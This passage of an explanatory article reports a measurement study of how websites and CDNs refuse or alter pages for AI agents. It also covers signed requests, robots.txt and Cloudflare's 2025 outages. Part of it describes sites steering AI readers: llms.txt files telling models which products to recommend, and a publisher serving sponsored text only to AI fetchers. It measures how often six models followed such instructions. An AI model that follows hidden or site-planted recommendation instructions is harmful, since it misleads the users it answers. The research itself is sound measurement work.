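5. It counted a page as altered only if the difference was larger than the page's own changes could explain. The threshold allowed chance to flag about 1% of sites at most.

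Fourteen of the 15 visitors differed from Chrome only in their user-agent string. The other used Chrome's user-agent string but requested a simplified text version of the page.

Chen and colleagues started with the 10,000 most popular domains. They left out those that served no web page to Chrome and merged duplicates, such as one search engine's national versions, which left 4,705 sites. Sites that refused Chrome itself also dropped out, so the true refusal rates may be higher. These shares of sites refused each visitor:

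| Name given | University network | Home connection | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (collects training data for OpenAI) | 26.2% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| python-requests (a common scripting tool) | 23.1% | 17.6% | 13.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| ChatGPT-User (opens pages that ChatGPT's users ask for) | 21.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Claude-User (does the same for Anthropic's users) | 17.7% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
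| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The unknown bot also identified itself as a bot, so about three quarters of the refusals of ChatGPT's name were due to that particular name. But sites refused Googlebot and a plain scripting tool about as often as ChatGPT's name, which suggests that many of them block any automated visitor whose name they recognise. When Chen and colleagues revisited the sites four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred.

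The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the university figures cover up to three pages per site and count the site if any of them refused, while the other two cover only the homepages of a smaller sample. Chen and colleagues still found three to four points fewer refusals over the home connection on sites they could reach from every network. The low data-centre figures are more surprising, because filters tend to treat such addresses as suspect. Perhaps the strictest sites refused even Chrome from there and so dropped out of the count.

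Of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million in popularity, between 7.8% and 10.9% refused the names that AI companies use to open pages for their users. About a fifth refused training crawlers. The volume of training traffic may be one reason. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that AI training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests it could classify by purpose in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

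Altered pages were much rarer than refusals. Between 3.2% and 4.6% of popular sites altered a page for a given AI name, but 2.9% also did so for the unknown bot. The method compares text, so it would have missed a changed photograph. Chen and colleagues checked the suspicious cases by hand and found four sites that sent text to AI systems but not to browsers. Two of them offered documentation for coding agents, and another had a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to every AI name, but not in the page it sent to people or Googlebot. A report that Chen and colleagues cite identifies the publisher as Time.

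Sites more often address AI systems openly. About 17% of the domains that returned a page published an llms.txt file, a guide to the site for language models, and about 70 of these files included instructions on how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. Chen and colleagues gave six openly available models questions to which such an instruction was relevant. The answers matched the instruction 56.9% of the time when the file contained it and 50.0% of the time when the researchers had removed it, so the instructions had a real but small effect.

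Refusals affected answers far more. When the models got a block page instead of the real page, their answers were materially different in nearly every case. The test used only 38 refused pages, and a model that honestly reported being blocked would presumably count as giving a different answer. The result therefore shows that users lose information, but not how often an agent misleads them about it.

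### Where the refusals come from

Cloudflare and Akamai, another large CDN, stand in front of 49% of the popular sites and account for 75% of the refusals of AI names. Sites behind these two companies therefore average about three times as many refusals as other sites. They aren't necessarily three times as likely to refuse any AI agent at all, because one site can refuse several names. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name, 726 refused all eight.

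Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, also found a concentrated market. It detected a named anti-bot service on 18.5% of the landing pages in its data. Cloudflare's product made up 75.9% of those detections and Akamai's 7.7%.

The concentration doesn't show that the two companies decided to refuse the agents. Most refusals behind them carried the company's own block page or challenge, which identifies whose system refused the visitor but not whether the company or the site's owner chose to do so. A shop that has had trouble with scrapers is more likely to hire Cloudflare, and might have refused just as many bots with its own filter. The differences between industries suggest that site owners' concerns matter. Travel sites refused the user-requested AI fetchers 37% of the time and the unknown bot 18% of the time, compared with 11.5% and 3.4% for software and documentation sites.

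The companies' products also seem to affect which bots a site refuses. Of the sites behind Akamai, 32% refused the unknown bot and 45% refused requests using ChatGPT's name. Of those behind Cloudflare, only 0.9% refused the unknown bot, but 27% refused requests using ChatGPT's name. Chen and colleagues conclude that Akamai's filters target bots in general and Cloudflare's have a rule for AI names. Any difference between the two companies' customers could hardly explain a gap as wide as 32% against 0.9%.

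Many site owners have probably never looked at the setting. Among the less popular sites behind Cloudflare, 25% refused GPTBot and only 9% refused ChatGPT-User. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a default rule against training crawlers, which is plausible, since small sites rarely write their own rules. Cloudflare's newer default against agents can't explain many refusals on the popular sites, because it applied only to domains that had joined since mid-September. Cloudflare and Akamai would have to publish how many customers had changed each setting before readers could distinguish the customers' choices from the companies' defaults.

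Agent developers can't easily find out about these rules in advance. In 88% of cases where a site refused a user-requested fetcher, the site's robots.txt file did not disallow that fetcher. Of the sites whose robots.txt did disallow a fetcher, 62% served it anyway.

A site can refuse an agent without declaring it in robots.txt and still be consistent. It may welcome the real ChatGPT and refuse impostors, a policy that robots.txt can't express because it lists agents by name and has no means of verifying who is using a name. But the developer of a refused agent can't tell whether the site objects to AI, to that company, or only to an unproven claim of identity. Small mail senders have to guess in a similar way when a large provider distrusts them.

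### Refused under its own name, admitted from its own address

Chen and colleagues sent requests under OpenAI's and Anthropic's names from IP addresses that belonged to neither company. To see how sites treat genuine requests, they asked Anthropic's fetcher to open 326 URLs. The fetcher gives the same name, Claude-User, but connects from an IP address range that Anthropic publishes.

The sample included 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to the researchers' copy. Anthropic's fetcher received 77% of them, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. It declined to fetch another 14%, for instance because robots.txt disallowed it, and sites blocked only 2%. The fetcher received 90% of the refused pages behind Akamai and 80% of those behind Cloudflare, the two large CDNs.

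Most of the 17.7% refusal rate for Claude-User therefore reflects how sites treat a client that uses that name but can't prove its identity. If the result for pages also held for whole sites, the real fetcher would fail to get a page on about 4% of popular sites, and on many of those it would itself have declined to fetch the page.

Signed requests would let any operator prove its identity without owning an address range, as Chen and colleagues infer, but their experiment doesn't show that this proof would get the operator admitted. The real fetcher differed from the copy in both its address and its software, and they did not test signatures. They also tested only one company, which is well known. Perplexity, which Cloudflare removed from its list of verified bots in 2025, might have fared worse from its own addresses.

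A site or its CDN may still reject a signed request from an operator it doesn't recognize, and Cloudflare approves signed agents only if they also follow its policy.

The results for the unknown bot also weaken the claim that honest identification greatly reduces access for everyone except large companies. A university that sends a crawler under a new name is in that bot's position, and 5.7% of popular sites would refuse it. A signature could restore access to those sites at most, and most of the sites regained would be behind Akamai. The 21.2% figure applies to those who use a famous name but can't prove it. Someone who runs a well-known company's agent on a home computer may be in that position, because the requests come from a home IP address. A signature wouldn't easily solve this, since a signing key stored on millions of home computers would be easy to steal.

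The advantage of an obscure name may not last. If a small developer's agent becomes popular, filter operators will probably add its name to their lists, and the developer will then need to prove the agent's identity.

A direct test of signatures would need at least two operators to cooperate, one famous and one unknown. Each would send the same requests from the same address and sign half of them. If signing helped only the famous operator, approval would matter more than proof of identity. If it helped both, Chen and colleagues' inference would be much stronger. They list signed requests among the experiments they would like to do next.

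### The price of an honest name

Chen and colleagues' program would have avoided most of the refusals it received under AI names by giving a browser's name instead. An operator that declares its agent honestly can therefore lose access that a less honest one keeps. DNSSEC likewise carried a risk only for the domain owners who adopted it.

Site owners are being reasonable. They may want fewer bots of all kinds, but they can refuse only those they recognise, and bots that give their names are the easiest to recognise. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that naming and signing are voluntary and that some browsing agents do neither. In their test, Cloudflare's detection caught only one of seven agents. The test covered a single website, and Cloudflare may have improved its detection since, but the result suggests that a rule against declared agents fails to block most undeclared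 ones.

This makes user-agent strings less useful to everyone. If honest operators see that disguised agents fare better, some will stop declaring their own, and site owners will know less about their visitors. Researchers who study agents on the web would also lose a source of data.

Site owners could reduce the incentive to disguise agents by treating a declared agent no worse than an anonymous visitor that behaves the same way, for example by giving both the same request limit. They could also give verified agents an advantage over anonymous visitors, such as a higher limit. Better detection of disguised agents would reduce the incentive too, but it would wrongly block some people and make sites more dependent on the companies that sell it.

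### Earlier counts, and a missing one

Many earlier studies measured what sites announced in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao compiled a list of 63 AI-related user agents to do this in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). According to Chen and colleagues, they also recorded whether sites served visitors using those names, and found refusals that robots.txt did not mention. Enze Liu and co-authors had found the same for Anthropic's crawlers. In 2023, Intumwayase and co-authors had compared 270,000 pages under the names of different browsers and found no difference before scripts ran. Sites evidently respond much more to whether a visitor identifies itself as a bot than to which browser it claims to be.

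No public figure shows how much agent traffic is signed. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* charts AI bots' purposes, the error codes they receive and the standards that sites adopt, but not the share of requests that are signed. Cloudflare's public directory gives the location of a bot's signing keys, as in Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for Cloudflare Agent Readiness*, so an outsider could count the operators that have keys. But that count would treat a tiny diagnostic tool the same as ChatGPT and wouldn't show how many requests either one signs. Cloudflare could presumably publish the share of signed requests, since it checks signatures for a large part of the web.

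The best available data on adoption concern websites, and they show little preparation for agents. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding types such as advertising servers that agents have no reason to visit. webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026) gives the results from April:

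| Feature | Sites that had it |
|---|---|
| A robots.txt file | 78% |
| Preferences in robots.txt about how AI may use the content | 4% |
| Simplified text on request | 3.9% |
| Either of two directories that tell agents which services a site offers | Fewer than 15 sites |

In April, 96% of these sites had not used Cloudflare's format to state what AI companies may do with their content. Low figures for this and the other recent features are unsurprising, since they have had much less time to spread than robots.txt, which is decades old.

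The IETF group adopted the signature protocol as its own draft only in September 2026, weeks before Chen and colleagues' measurements. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for letting sites publish terms for agents, notes that the protocol still needs a standard way to show who delegated a task to an agent and what the agent may do.

### When the filter itself fails

A site that relies on a CDN to sort its visitors can also go offline when the CDN's software fails. On 18 November 2025, a fault in Cloudflare's bot-management system made thousands of sites unreachable, including X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames bot management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025).

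The system scores each request for how likely it is to be automated, using a file of traits that Cloudflare updates every few minutes and sends to all its machines. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions that morning had filled the file with duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. When the longer file exceeded that limit, the software crashed and visitors got an error page. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, also found that requests failed when the bot-management system tried to evaluate them.

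Engineers had updated only part of the database, so the file the system produced every five minutes could be good or bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare at first suspected an attack. Failures began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) later put the length of the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes.

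The fault also affected Cloudflare products unrelated to sorting bots. Many people could not log in to their employers' systems through Cloudflare Access, and Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost a source of reputation data. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHAs, stopped loading. Because Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own login page, most customers who weren't already logged in could not log in to change their settings.

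An older version of Cloudflare's software showed no error pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of people.

A company that bypassed Cloudflare during the Cloudflare outage got its site back but lost Cloudflare's protection. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected companies to ask themselves, including who had approved emergency DNS changes and what they planned to fall back on next time.

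Two hours and ten minutes is 0.025% of a year, and a small site's own server might easily be down for longer. But independent servers seldom fail at the same time, whereas the failure of a single CDN may cut a customer off from both a shop and its competitors. A shared service for checking agents would carry the same risk.

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for 28% of the company's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). Both outages began when Cloudflare sent a change to its whole network within seconds. The company had considered that speed an advantage because it let engineers respond quickly to new attacks.

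The follow-up to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a programme of repairs that the company had finished by spring 2026. Cloudflare now introduces most changes of this kind gradually and reverses them automatically if errors appear. Staff have backup ways into 18 important internal services. If the bot-management system receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the previous one, or lets visitors through if there is no previous file.

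Letting everyone in is sensible for a newspaper, which loses more from an outage than from an hour of extra bots. A bank that relied on a CDN to check agents' signatures before accepting payments might prefer to block all agents until the checks worked again. The CDN would have to let each customer choose in advance, because many customers could not log in during the November 2025 outage.
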